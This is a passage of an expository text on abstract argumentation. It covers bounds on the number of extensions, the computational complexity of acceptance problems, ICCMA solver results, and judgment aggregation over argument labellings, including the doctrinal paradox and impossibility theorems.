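| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 |

Two preferred extensions that differ on k pairs are at distance 2k, so with 20 pairs the distances range from 2 to 40. A million positions are too many to read, so a group might prefer to pick out a few representative ones, as in the later case of the Canadian debate on electoral reform.

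Groups of three mutually attacking arguments can produce more preferred extensions than pairs. Baumann and Strass (2014), in *On the Maximal and Average Numbers of Stable Extensions*, consider groups of k arguments that all attack one another. Each group has k stable extensions, one for each member, so n arguments divided into groups of k have k^(n/k). This number peaks at k = e, about 2.718, and the best whole number is 3, which gives 3^(n/3), or about 1.442ⁿ, compared with 1.414ⁿ for pairs. Forty arguments arranged as twelve triples and two pairs have 4 × 3¹² = 2,125,764 stable extensions, about twice as many as twenty pairs.

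Baumann and Strass prove that no graph of the same size has more stable extensions. If we delete all self-attacks and make every other attack mutual, each stable extension remains stable, so the number of stable extensions cannot fall. In the new graph, the stable extensions are the conflict-free sets to which we can add nothing without creating a conflict. Moon and Moser proved in 1965 that the maximum number of such sets in a graph with n nodes is 3^(n/3) if n is a multiple of three, and slightly less otherwise.

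Dunne, Dvořák and colleagues (2015), in *Characteristics of Multiple Viewpoints in Abstract Argumentation*, extend the bound to preferred, semi-stable and stage extensions. For preferred extensions, they delete every argument that belongs to none of them and make the remaining attacks mutual. As in Bench-Capon's proof about even cycles, for any two preferred extensions, some argument in one conflicts with some argument in the other. These arguments still conflict in the new graph, so the two extensions lie inside different preferred extensions there, and the new graph has at least as many as the old one. Every preferred extension of the new graph is stable, so the bound for stable extensions applies.

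The number of complete extensions can exceed this bound. Separate pairs have 3^(n/2) of them, and Ulbricht (2021), in *On the Maximal Number of Complete Extensions in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, proves that this is the maximum when n is even. So no graph with 40 arguments has more complete extensions than the one in the last row of the table. A graph can have even more admissible sets. Forty arguments with no attacks have 2⁴⁰ admissible sets, about a trillion, but only one complete extension.

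Much of this growth comes from mutual attacks. In *Enumeration of Preferred Extensions in Almost Oriented Digraphs*, Gaspers and Li (2019) show that without them the number of preferred extensions grows no faster than about 1.232ⁿ. They point out that people can often resolve a mutual attack by deciding which argument is stronger, as with the preference that settled the Nixon diamond. They also construct graphs without mutual attacks in which the number still grows like 3^(n/6), about 1.201ⁿ.

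Typical graphs may fall far below these maxima. Baumann and Strass generated about a million random graphs with 50 arguments, 400 for each possible number of attacks. At least two thirds had no stable extension, and almost all had at most one. However, real disputes are not random graphs, and they left those for later work.

The number of attacks alone also does not determine how many extensions there are. If A attacks B, the only stable extension is {A}. Adding an attack from B to A produces a second one, {B}, but adding an attack from A to itself instead leaves none.

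### What makes an evaluation hard to find

A graph can have many extensions and still be easy to reason about. In the graph of twenty pairs, it is easy to see that every argument is credulously accepted and none is sceptically accepted. Complexity theory measures difficulty by how the work grows with the size of the graph in the worst case.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's size, such as n³. Computing the grounded extension takes polynomial time, because the procedure that settled the quarrel over negotiations ends after at most n rounds, and each round only goes through the list of attacks. Trying every set of arguments does not take polynomial time. A graph with 100 arguments has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ sets, and a computer that checked a trillion of them per second would need about 40 billion years.

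For other questions, an answer may be hard to find but easy to check. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is in NP because any admissible set that contains the argument can serve as the proof, since every such set lies inside a preferred extension. The problem is also *NP-complete*, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

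Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder still. To show that an argument is not in every preferred extension, one could present a preferred extension that omits it. But checking that this extension is preferred requires ruling out every larger admissible set, which is already a hard problem. In *Complexity results and algorithms for argumentation*, Wallner (2014) describes almost all reasoning tasks in abstract argumentation as intractable, some at the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, which ranks problems by how many nested searches of this kind they involve.

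| Question about an argument | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | polynomial time |
| Is it in every complete extension? | polynomial time |
| Is it in some preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in some stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete (second level) |

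In the class *coNP*, the counterpart of NP, every "no" answer has a short proof, such as a stable extension that omits the argument. The second row is easy because the grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, so an argument belongs to every complete extension exactly when it belongs to the grounded one. A computer can therefore answer the question for a graph with three and a half billion complete extensions by computing only the grounded one.

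### From a logical formula to a graph

To prove that credulous acceptance is NP-complete, one shows that it can express a problem already known to be NP-complete, usually *satisfiability*. This is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause consists of variables or negated variables joined by "or".

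Fichte and colleagues give the standard translation. Each variable x becomes two arguments, x and x̄ (not x), which attack each other. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks φ, the argument for the whole formula. We can read a clause's argument as the objection "this clause is false". Any true part of the clause refutes this objection, so the argument for each part attacks it.

Take the formula (x or y) and (not x or not y), which is true when exactly one of x and y is true. With C1 for the first clause and C2 for the second, the graph has seven arguments and ten attacks:

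- x ⇄ x̄ and y ⇄ ȳ
- x → C1 and y → C1
- x̄ → C2 and ȳ → C2
- C1 → φ and C2 → φ

A stable extension must contain one argument from each of the two pairs, and these choices determine the rest. For example, if it contains x and y, C1 is out. Both attackers of C2 are out too, so C2 is in and φ is out.

| x | y | Stable extension | Status of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | {x, y, C2} | out |
| true | false | {x, ȳ, φ} | in |
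| false | true | {x̄, y, φ} | in |
| false | false | {x̄, ȳ, C1} | out |

Two of the four stable extensions accept φ, and they correspond to the two assignments that make the formula true. The same reasoning works for any formula. An admissible set that contains φ must attack every clause's argument, and only the arguments for a clause's literals can do that. Since the set cannot contain both x and x̄, it describes an assignment that makes every clause true. Conversely, if an assignment makes the formula true, the arguments for its true literals, together with φ, form an admissible set.

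If we add the clauses (x or not y) and (not x or y), no assignment makes the formula true. The graph then has nine arguments and still four stable extensions, but none of them accepts φ. In general, a formula with v variables and m clauses becomes a graph with only 2v + m + 1 arguments but 2ᵛ stable extensions. There may be just one that accepts φ, and no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly. A fast algorithm for credulous acceptance would also solve satisfiability quickly.

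Adding one argument, b, turns the original example into a question about sceptical acceptance. Let b attack itself, y and ȳ, and let φ attack b. Accepting y or ȳ now requires accepting φ, because only φ can defend them against b. The preferred extensions are {x, ȳ, φ} and {x̄, y, φ}, so φ is sceptically accepted. This happens because for each value of x, some value of y makes the formula true. With many variables in place of x and many in place of y, checking this means going through every combination of values for the first group and searching each time for suitable values for the second.

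### What solvers manage

Programs that evaluate graphs often translate in the opposite direction. As Dvořák and Dunne explain in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, one can write a formula whose satisfying assignments correspond to the acceptable sets of a graph, and give it to a SAT solver, a program that finds such assignments. A single formula of reasonable size is not enough for problems at the second level, so Dvořák, Järvisalo and colleagues (2014) call the SAT solver repeatedly. In their first experiments, this method outperformed existing systems.

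The latest results come from the 2025 International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA). *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, 2025) describes a main track with 322 graphs of at least 100 arguments each. Each solver had 1,200 seconds of computing time per graph. Its score for each graph was the number of seconds it took, or 2,400 if it reached the limit, so lower scores are better.

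The solver mu-toksia won for credulous acceptance under preferred semantics, with an average score of 88. Since each failure scores 2,400, it failed on at most 11 of the 322 graphs. It also won for sceptical acceptance, with an average of 127, which means at most 17 failures. The gap between the two problems is therefore much smaller on these graphs than in the theoretical worst case. The results may not hold for graphs that people draw from real disputes, because most of these graphs came from generators and the organisers chose the arguments to ask about at random.

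No solver was best at every task. ICCMA's *Results and Data* (2025) lists Fudge first for finding one preferred extension and Scallop first for finding one stable extension. By the winners' scores, the hardest task was finding the ideal extension, the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. Fudge won that task with an average score of 200.

The organisers required any solver that answered "yes" to a question about credulous acceptance to supply a set of arguments as evidence, which they then checked. In a separate track, solvers had only 60 seconds and did not have to guarantee correct answers. Scallop still answered 304 of the 322 questions about credulous acceptance correctly, and the best solver for sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics got 306 right.

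These successes do not extend to listing or counting all the extensions. Apostolakis and colleagues note that the competition dropped listing in 2021 and counting in 2023. Gaspers and Li prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can list all preferred extensions in time polynomial in the combined size of the graph and the list, so the possible length of the list is not the only difficulty.

### Searching for the farthest pair

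For complete and stable semantics, Fichte and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a graph has two extensions at distance exactly k, or at distance at least k. This is the same complexity class as deciding whether some extension contains a given argument, because two proposed sets can still be checked quickly. Under preferred semantics, finding two extensions at distance exactly k rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, since checking each set is hard. More surprisingly, deciding whether a graph has two conflict-free sets at distance k is NP-complete, although nearly every other question about such sets takes polynomial time.

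Proving that k is the largest distance also requires showing that no two extensions are farther apart, which combines an NP question with a coNP question. Testing a few values of k is not enough, because the possible distances can have gaps. For example, the four stable extensions in the formula example are 4 or 6 apart. Fichte and colleagues use a graph with the same pattern of extensions to illustrate this. A distance of 5 is impossible because all four sets have three members, which makes every distance even. A distance of 2 does not occur because changing one variable also changes which of C1, C2 and φ is in the extension.

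They tested a prototype on 270 graphs from the ICCMA 2025 collection, each with at most 1,000 arguments, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. The prototype found an optimal answer under at least one semantics for 145 of the graphs. For the rest, either there was no solution or the prototype ran out of time. The table covers the successful runs.

| Semantics | Largest distance, average | Largest distance, median | Smallest distance, average | Smallest distance, median |
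|---|---|---|---|---|
| admissible sets | 102.4 | 71 | 1.0 | 1 |
| complete | 88.7 | 77 | 6.9 | 1 |
| stable | 101.5 | 93 | 12.5 | 2 |

Two different stable extensions are always at least 2 apart, since neither can contain the other. The median of 2 therefore means that at least half of these graphs had two stable extensions that differed only by exchanging one argument for another. Many of the same graphs also had extensions that differed on dozens of arguments. Someone who looked at just two extensions could easily misjudge how much a graph's extensions differ.

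The rows are not directly comparable. Every stable extension is complete, so on any one graph the largest distance between stable extensions cannot exceed the largest between complete ones. Yet the average is higher for stable extensions, so the rows must cover different graphs.

### Infinite graphs

On infinite graphs, even the grounded extension can be impossible to compute. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation (Extended Version)*, show that problems based on admissible sets become much easier, though not necessarily solvable, if each argument has only finitely many attackers. According to *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, from October 2026, a program that can list each argument's attackers can eventually confirm that an argument is in the grounded extension, but no program can always detect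 that one is not. For credulous acceptance under preferred semantics, a program can always eventually detect that an argument is not accepted, but cannot always confirm that one is.

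## A murder case and three detectives: voting on each argument

A doctor who finds three defensible options can simply choose one. A group whose members have already chosen different options, and who must now give a single answer, has a harder task. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, illustrate it with a murder investigation and three arguments:

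- a1: There is evidence that the suspect was at a party.
- a2: There is evidence that he was at the crime scene.
- a3: He is innocent, by the presumption of innocence.

He cannot have been in both places, so a1 and a2 attack each other. The evidence from the scene also counts against his innocence, so the graph is

a1 ⇄ a2 → a3.

It has three complete labellings.

| Labelling | a1 (party) | a2 (scene) | a3 (innocent) |
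|---|---|---|---|
| accepts the alibi | in | out | in |
| accepts the evidence from the scene | out | in | out |
| abstains | undecided | undecided | undecided |

Three detectives on the case have the same evidence and agree on what the arguments are and which ones attack which. Detective 1 accepts the alibi, while detectives 2 and 3 accept the evidence from the scene. Each position is defensible, but the detectives have to submit one report.

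Rahwan and Tohmé posed the general problem in *Judgement Aggregation Over Conflicting Arguments* (2010). Each of n agents submits a complete labelling of the same fixed graph. The list of their labellings (L₁, …, Lₙ) is a *profile*. An *aggregation rule* F turns a profile into one collective labelling, though it may give no result for some profiles, such as those with tied votes. Awad and colleagues compare the agents to jurors, who vote on the arguments that the lawyers present but do not add their own. A later case covers the different problem of agents who disagree about the attacks themselves.

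### Could everyone adopt the grounded labelling?

The detectives could avoid the problem by all adopting the grounded labelling, since each graph has exactly one. Awad and colleagues note that a vote restricted to this labelling cannot go wrong, because all the votes are the same.

In the murder case, however, the grounded labelling leaves all three arguments undecided, so it doesn't help a group that needs a verdict. The result would be the same even if all three detectives concluded that the suspect was at the scene, because the labelling depends only on the graph, not on what the detectives think of the evidence.

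The undecided label on a3 is also legally odd. The presumption of innocence is meant for cases where the evidence is inconclusive, yet here inconclusive evidence is enough to suspend it. In a graph that represented the legal rule, only proof of guilt would attack a3.

### Argument-wise plurality

The most obvious alternative is to vote on each argument separately. Under *argument-wise plurality*, each argument receives whichever of the three labels the most agents give it. If two labels tie for the most votes on some argument, the rule gives no result.

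The detectives reject a1, accept a2, and reject a3, each by two votes to one. The outcome is the labelling that detectives 2 and 3 submitted, which is complete.

In the eighteenth century, Condorcet proved a theorem that gives a good reason to count votes when a question has a right answer. As Grossi and Pigozzi recall in *Judgment Aggregation*, if jurors judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. If each juror has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a jury of three is right 78 per cent of the time, and in a jury of eleven about 92 per cent. Detectives who share one case file are not independent, though, because a misleading witness statement in the file can mislead all of them.

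The shape of the graph also helps the vote in the murder case. In every complete labelling, a1 and a3 have the same label, and a2 is in exactly when they are out. Each detective casts three votes but answers only the question of where the suspect was.

### A court that rejects a claim and every reason for rejecting it

Grossi and Pigozzi take a legal example with two questions from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. A defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Judge 1 thinks both conditions hold. Judge 2 thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. Judge 3 thinks the contract was invalid, but that the defendant did not do what it required.

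We can draw this dispute as a graph with five arguments. Let a be the claim that the defendant is liable. Two arguments attack it: b, that there was no valid contract, and c, that there was no breach. Each has an opponent, b′ (the contract was valid) and c′ (there was a breach), and the two members of each pair attack each other:

b′ ⇄ b → a ← c ⇄ c′.

| | a (liable) | b (no contract) | b′ (contract) | c (no breach) | c′ (breach) |
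|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | in | out | in | out | in |
| Judge 2 | out | out | in | in | out |
| Judge 3 | out | in | out | out | in |
| Plurality | out | out | in | out | in |

Each judge's row is a complete labelling, but the last row is not. Argument a is out even though both its attackers are out, so the court rejects the claim against the defendant and every objection to it. Awad and colleagues use this graph and these votes to show that argument-wise plurality can fail.

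Kornhauser and Sager called this problem the *doctrinal paradox*. The defendant wins if the court votes directly on liability, but loses if it votes on the two conditions and infers the verdict. They recommended that courts vote in each case on which procedure to use. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called the problem a *discursive dilemma*, because it can affect any group that votes on connected questions. He and Christian List then added the legal rule to the propositions on which the judges vote. All three judges accept the rule and a majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects liability, so the court contradicts itself. In an argumentation framework, the attacks take the place of the legal rule.

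Condorcet found a similar difficulty with preferences. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates in the order x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so the group's preferences form a circle although no voter's preferences do.

A similar problem arises with quantities. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output (GDP), which is the product of the other two.

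| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the medians do not, since 106,000 times 26 million is 2,756 billion, which is not the median GDP. The averages don't multiply correctly either, since the average GDP is about 3,016 billion, while the product of the other two averages is 3,090 billion.

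Rahwan and Tohmé had already found a graph with four arguments in which majorities reject all four. The murder case can produce the same result if we change the evidence so that there are three incompatible theories of how the suspect killed the victim, and each detective accepts a different one. The theories attack one another, and all attack the presumption of innocence. All three detectives reject that presumption, but each theory also loses by two votes to one. The group therefore concludes that the suspect is guilty but rejects every theory of how he did it.

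### Conditions on a rule

Plurality might be a bad rule. To find out whether a better one exists, Awad and colleagues list conditions that a reasonable rule might meet, most of them adapted from voting theory.

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every profile of complete labellings. *No-tie universal domain* requires this only for profiles without ties.
- *Collective rationality*: the result is always a complete labelling.
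- *Anonymity*: if the agents exchange labellings among themselves, the result stays the same.
- *Independence*: the collective label of an argument depends only on the labels that the agents give to that argument. If Lᵢ(x) = L′ᵢ(x) for every agent i, then F(L)(x) = F(L′)(x).
- *Weak systematicity*: the rule also treats all arguments alike. If Lᵢ(x) = L′ᵢ(y) for every agent i, then F(L)(x) = F(L′)(y). Taking x and y to be the same argument gives independence.
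- *Strong systematicity*: the rule treats the three labels alike too. If every agent's label for x in one profile results from his label for y in another by the same exchange of labels, such as swapping "in" and "undecided", the collective labels must differ by that exchange as well.
- *Unanimity*: if all agents submit the same labelling, it is the result.
- *Supportiveness*: an argument never receives a collective label that no agent gave it.

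Supportiveness implies unanimity, because if everyone submits the same labelling, no other label has any support. Argument-wise plurality meets all these conditions except universal domain, which fails when votes tie, and collective rationality, which fails in the contract case.

We can resolve ties by labelling every tied argument undecided. This new rule covers all profiles, but it violates strong systematicity because it treats "undecided" differently from the other labels. It also violates supportiveness when half the agents accept an argument and half reject it. Awad and colleagues think "undecided" may be a reasonable compromise then, and they define a weaker version of supportiveness that applies only to the labels "in" and "out".

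### Four impossibility theorems

Awad and colleagues prove four theorems of the same form. In each, there is a graph for which no rule satisfies all the listed conditions whenever the number of agents is of a certain kind.

| Theorem | Number of agents | Conditions that no rule can satisfy together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | divisible by three | universal domain, anonymity, strong systematicity |
| 2 | even | universal domain, anonymity, strong systematicity, collective rationality |
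| 3 | even | universal domain, anonymity, weak systematicity, collective rationality, unanimity |
| 4 | divisible by three | no-tie universal domain, anonymity, weak systematicity, collective rationality, supportiveness |

Theorem 1 follows from a three-way tie. Suppose a third of the detectives accept a1, a third reject it and a third are undecided. Then those who accepted a1 reject it, those who rejected it become undecided, and those who were undecided accept it. Strong systematicity requires the collective label to change in the same way. But a third of the detectives still choose each label, so anonymity requires the collective label to stay the same.

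The proof of Theorem 2 uses an argument that can be out or undecided but never in, with half the agents choosing each of the two possible labels. If the halves swap labellings, anonymity keeps the result the same, but strong systematicity requires a result of "out" to become "undecided" and vice versa. So the result can't be either label, and collective rationality excludes "in". Supportiveness would also exclude "in", since nobody voted for it.

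Both theorems depend on ties and on treating "undecided" exactly like the other two labels. Someone who regards "undecided" as a middle position has no reason to accept strong systematicity, so Theorems 3 and 4 are more troubling because they don't assume it.

The proof of Theorem 3 uses a1 and a2 from the murder case but replaces the presumption of innocence with h, the default assumption that the suspect stayed at home. Both a1 and a2 attack h. Half the detectives accept only a1, and half accept only a2. All of them reject h, because either argument implies that the suspect was out. Suppose some rule satisfies all five conditions.

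The collective label of h must be out. Awad and colleagues infer this directly from unanimity, but their condition applies only when everyone submits the same labelling of the whole graph, and here the detectives agree on h alone. The inference also needs independence, which follows from weak systematicity. If all the detectives accepted a1, unanimity would make their shared labelling the result, with h out. The votes on h are the same in both cases, so independence makes h out in the divided group too. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) defines unanimity for each argument separately, which makes this step unnecessary.

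Next, a1 and a2 must receive the same collective label. If the two halves exchange labellings, each detective gives a2 the label he previously gave a1, so by weak systematicity the new collective label of a2 equals the old collective label of a1. By anonymity, the exchange does not change the collective label of a2, so a1 and a2 had the same collective label before the exchange.

Since h is out, collective rationality requires a1 or a2 to be in. They have the same label, so both are in. This is a contradiction, because they attack each other.

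The theorem covers only even groups, but the same reasoning works for any group of two or more, including odd ones, if the graph may vary with the size of the group. In this version, n detectives consider n incompatible theories of the crime, all of which attack the presumption of innocence, and each detective accepts a different theory. Every theory then has one vote in favour and n − 1 against, so all the theories receive the same label. The presumption of innocence must be out, because everyone rejects it, so at least one theory must be in. Since the theories share a label, all of them are in, although they attack one another.

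The proof of Theorem 4 uses the contract case. Judges 1, 2 and 3 label a in, out, out; b out, out, in; and c out, in, out. Each argument therefore has one vote for "in" and two for "out". If judges 1 and 3 swap labellings, the votes on b become in, out, out, the same as the original votes on a. By weak systematicity and anonymity, a and b must then have the same collective label, as in the previous proof. Swapping the labellings of judges 1 and 2 instead shows in the same way that c shares this label.

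The shared label cannot be "in", because b attacks a. It cannot be "out", because a would then have no accepted attacker. The only remaining label is "undecided", and supportiveness excludes it because no judge is undecided about anything. The example extends to larger groups divisible by three if a third of the agents submit each labelling. No argument has a tied vote, so a better tie-breaking rule would not help.

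The proof needs supportiveness because otherwise the court could leave every argument undecided, which is the grounded labelling. Rahwan and Tohmé give a similar reason for requiring unanimity in their impossibility theorem. Without it, a group could settle every disagreement by choosing the third label, undecided. On the graph with a1, a2 and h, the rule that always leaves everything undecided satisfies every condition in Theorem 3 except unanimity.

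Other rules also fail only one of the five conditions. A rule that lets one detective always decide violates only anonymity. Plurality with ties labelled undecided violates only collective rationality. The group could also vote on whole labellings and adopt the one that most agents submit, using a fixed order to break ties. Dietrich and List call this the *global plurality rule*. It violates only weak systematicity, since it always returns somebody's complete labelling, but it ignores partial agreement between different labellings. In the contract case, each labelling has one vote, so the fixed order would decide the verdict.

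### What plurality guarantees

Argument-wise plurality has one reassuring property. Awad and colleagues prove that if all agents submit complete labellings, the group never accepts two arguments when one attacks the other. Suppose b attacks a and the group accepts both. Write in(x) and out(x) for the number of agents who give x each label. Then

in(a) > out(a) ≥ in(b) > out(b) ≥ in(a).

The strict inequalities hold because the group accepts a and b. The others hold because any agent who accepts b must reject a, and any agent who accepts a must reject b. Together, the inequalities imply that in(a) is greater than itself, which is impossible. The proof needs only a plurality for each argument, not a majority.

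The result can still break the labelling rules in four other ways. The contract case shows one, a rejected argument without an accepted attacker. The other three occur only when agents are undecided about some argument. Suppose an argument z has two attackers, x and y.

- *Accepted with an undecided attacker.* Three agents reject x and y and accept z. Two accept x, are undecided about y and reject z. Two reject x and are undecided about y and z. The group accepts z by three votes to two and two, but is undecided about y by four votes to three.
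- *Undecided with an accepted attacker.* Three agents accept x and so reject z. Two are undecided about x, and two reject x but are undecided about y, so all four are undecided about z. The group accepts x with three votes but is undecided about z with four.
- *Undecided without an undecided attacker.* One agent rejects x and is undecided about y, another does the reverse, and both are undecided about z. A third rejects x and y and accepts z. The group rejects x and y by two votes to one, so z should be in, but two of the three agents are undecided about it.

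Awad and colleagues then ask whether it helps to restrict which labellings the agents may submit.

| Fault in the collective labelling | Grounded votes | Stable votes | Semi-stable, preferred or complete votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepted, with an accepted attacker | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| accepted, with an undecided attacker | impossible | impossible | possible |
| rejected, without an accepted attacker | impossible | possible | possible |
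| undecided, with an accepted attacker | impossible | impossible | possible |
| undecided, without an undecided attacker | impossible | impossible | possible |

Stable labellings leave no argument undecided, so by supportiveness the group's labelling doesn't either, and three of the faults disappear. The fault in the contract case remains, because all three judges submitted stable labellings. Requiring people to accept or reject every argument therefore does not prevent the discursive dilemma. Preferred labellings prevent no more of the faults than complete ones do.

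### Why changing the majority threshold does not help

Chen and Endriss, in *Aggregating Alternative Extensions of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, consider agents who submit sets of accepted arguments instead of labellings. Under a *quota rule*, the group accepts an argument if at least q of its n members do. Strict majority is one such rule. In one example, three agents accept an argument A, but each relies on a different argument, C, D or E, to defend it. Under the majority rule, the group accepts A but rejects C, D and E, which have only one vote each, so it accepts no argument that defends A against attack.

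Lowering the quota solves this problem but creates another. The three requirements for a complete extension favour different quotas:

- *No conflicts.* The quota should be more than n/2. Any two groups of supporters then share at least one agent, who would have had to accept both conflicting arguments. With a lower quota, some agents can vote in one argument while others vote in its attacker.
- *Defence of every member.* A quota of 1 always works, because whoever nominates an argument also nominates its defenders. If an argument's attacker has two or more attackers of its own, a higher quota can let the argument in without any of them.
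- *Inclusion of everything defended.* A quota of n always works. Any argument that the unanimously accepted set defends is one that each agent's own set defends too, so every agent already accepts it.

Chen and Endriss prove that no quota rule preserves admissibility on every graph, and that none preserves completeness either.

Voting under preferred or stable semantics has a further problem when the number of agents, n, is even. If half the agents submit one extension and half another, a quota of up to n/2 yields the union of the two sets, and a higher quota yields their intersection. Neither can be a preferred or stable extension, because no such extension contains another. This happens when two detectives disagree about the alibi. If n is odd and exactly two extensions are permitted, one extension has a strict majority, so majority voting selects it.

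### Graphs on which plurality is safe

The impossibility theorems show only that problems arise on certain graphs. Awad and colleagues describe two kinds of graph on which argument-wise plurality always yields a complete labelling if there are no ties.

In one kind of graph, each argument has at most one attacker that can ever be undecided. To see why this is enough, suppose first that b is the only attacker of a. Then a is in when b is out, out when b is in, and undecided when b is undecided, so the votes on a mirror the votes on b, and so do the collective labels. If a has other attackers, they are never undecided, so each has the same label in every complete labelling. If one of them is always in, then a is always out and everyone agrees. Attackers that are always out have no effect on a.

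Checking this condition only requires computing the grounded labelling and counting each argument's undecided attackers. Every complete labelling keeps the "in" and "out" labels of the grounded labelling, so an argument can be undecided exactly when the grounded labelling leaves it undecided. In the murder case, each argument has a single attacker, so plurality is safe however many detectives there are. In the contract case, a has two undecided attackers.

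The other kind of safe graph consists of separate parts, each of which concerns a single question. Two arguments are *in sync* if they have the same label in every complete labelling, or if, in every complete labelling, each is in exactly when the other is out. Awad and colleagues show that plurality is safe if all the arguments in each connected part of the graph are in sync. Suppose b and c both attack a, but both depend on the testimony of one witness, whose honesty is in dispute. If b and c always have the same label, having two attackers doesn't make plurality unsafe, because the agents are in effect voting on whether the witness is honest.

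Small changes to a graph can make plurality safe or unsafe. In the contract case, deleting either of two attacks makes it safe. If we delete the attack from b to b′, then b′ has no attackers and is always in, which leaves c as the only undecided attacker of a. If we instead delete the attack from b to a, the graph separates into two questions.

Grossi and Pigozzi report a related theorem for yes-or-no questions. Suppose every inconsistent set of answers contains one or two answers that are inconsistent on their own. With an odd number of voters, majority voting is then the only rule that is anonymous and monotonic, treats acceptance and rejection alike, and always produces a consistent and complete set of answers. A rule is monotonic if extra support for an accepted answer cannot cause its rejection. The theorem does not cover the contract case, because the answers "not liable", "valid contract"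 and "breach" conflict only when all three are combined.

### Should votes on one argument ignore the others?

Several of these proofs rely on independence, the requirement that each argument's label depend only on the votes on that argument. This seems reasonable for unconnected questions, but the attacks in an argumentation framework record how arguments bear on one another, and Awad and colleagues themselves call the need for independence "questionable". Dietrich and List raise the same doubt in their example of economic experts, since it is unclear why the group's estimate of GDP should ignore what its members think about the workforce and its productivity.

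Independence is usually defended on the grounds that it discourages dishonest voting. Suppose the court votes on whether the contract was valid and whether it was breached, and then infers whether the defendant is liable. If the judges vote honestly, he is. Judge 2 thinks he is not liable because there was no breach, but she is in the minority on that point. If she pretends to think that the contract was invalid, a majority rejects its validity and she gets the verdict she wants. Under independence, misreporting her view on the contract would not help her, because the court's verdict on liability would depend only on the judges' views about liability.

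Dietrich and List prove a general version of this. They assume that the possible answers to each question have an order, as labels do if we place "undecided" between "out" and "in". A rule is *manipulable* if someone can move the group's answer to a question closer to his own by misreporting his views. Every non-manipulable rule that covers all consistent profiles must satisfy independence, and it must also keep the group's position unchanged if one person switches to exactly that position. This theorem supplies the link between independence and honest voting that Awad and colleagues had left open for argumentation.

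But independence is not enough to ensure honesty. Suppose three agents reject an argument, two are undecided and a sixth accepts it. Under plurality the group rejects it. If the sixth agent pretends to be undecided, the vote is tied, and the version of the rule that labels ties undecided gives her a result she may prefer. Rahwan and Tohmé prove that plurality gives no reason to lie, but only for agents whose sole concern is whether the group adopts exactly their own labels on certain arguments. Such an agent gains nothing by withdrawing support from the label she wants.

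The median label, by contrast, is not manipulable in Dietrich and List's sense when the number of agents is odd. In the contract case, though, nobody is undecided, so the median agrees with the majority and the court still contradicts itself. Dietrich and List prove that whenever three or more answers can conflict without any smaller group of them conflicting, as in the contract case, no non-manipulable rule can cover all profiles, always give a consistent result, treat all agents alike and be neutral between any two positions that divide the group.

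How much this matters depends on the group. To manipulate a vote, a person has to know roughly how the others will vote and care more about the outcome than about giving an honest opinion. Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century mathematician whose voting method was open to manipulation, replied that it was "only intended for honest men". Detectives who want to find the murderer may be honest enough for the group to give up independence. They would still have to accept that the group may overrule a majority on a particular argument, as the court does when it infers liability that two of its three judges reject. Caminada and Pigozzi also give up independence, but in return they seek a verdict that contradicts no member's position.

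## A committee whose members must defend its verdict

In the murder case, a vote on each argument gives the detectives a complete labelling, so their report is consistent. But detective 1 may have to present it. If a journalist asks why the police think the suspect was at the scene, the detective has to argue for a claim he rejects and against an alibi he believes. Caminada and Pigozzi object to rules that allow this, because they want every member to be able to defend the group's verdict without arguing against his own view.

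In one example, three politicians must decide whether to nationalise a failing bank. They agree to do so if and only if the bank's survival is critical for Europe's financial sector and nationalisation is legal. Jean-Claude thinks that both conditions hold, Yves thinks that only the legal one does, and Jan Peter thinks that neither does. Majorities find that nationalisation is legal but that the bank is not critical, so the committee decides against nationalising it. This verdict is consistent, but Jean-Claude must defend it even though he would save the bank.

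Majority voting can also produce a consistent verdict that no member holds. Suppose three members vote on three unrelated questions, and each answers "no" to a different one and "yes" to the other two. The group answers "yes" to all three, so every member must defend one answer he thinks is wrong.

Caminada and Pigozzi use a distinction from Philip Pettit to argue that outvoted members need not always change their minds, even though Condorcet's theorem gives a reason to trust majorities. A witness who remembers a black getaway car may reasonably give way if several equally reliable witnesses remember a blue one. It is less reasonable to give way on the death penalty, because a person's view of it depends on many other beliefs. Labels in an argumentation framework also depend on one another, so Detective 1 cannot give up the alibi without giving up the suspect's innocence.

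### Compatible verdicts

For a labelling L, let in(L) be the set of arguments it accepts and out(L) the set it rejects. Two labellings L and M are *compatible* if neither accepts an argument that the other rejects:

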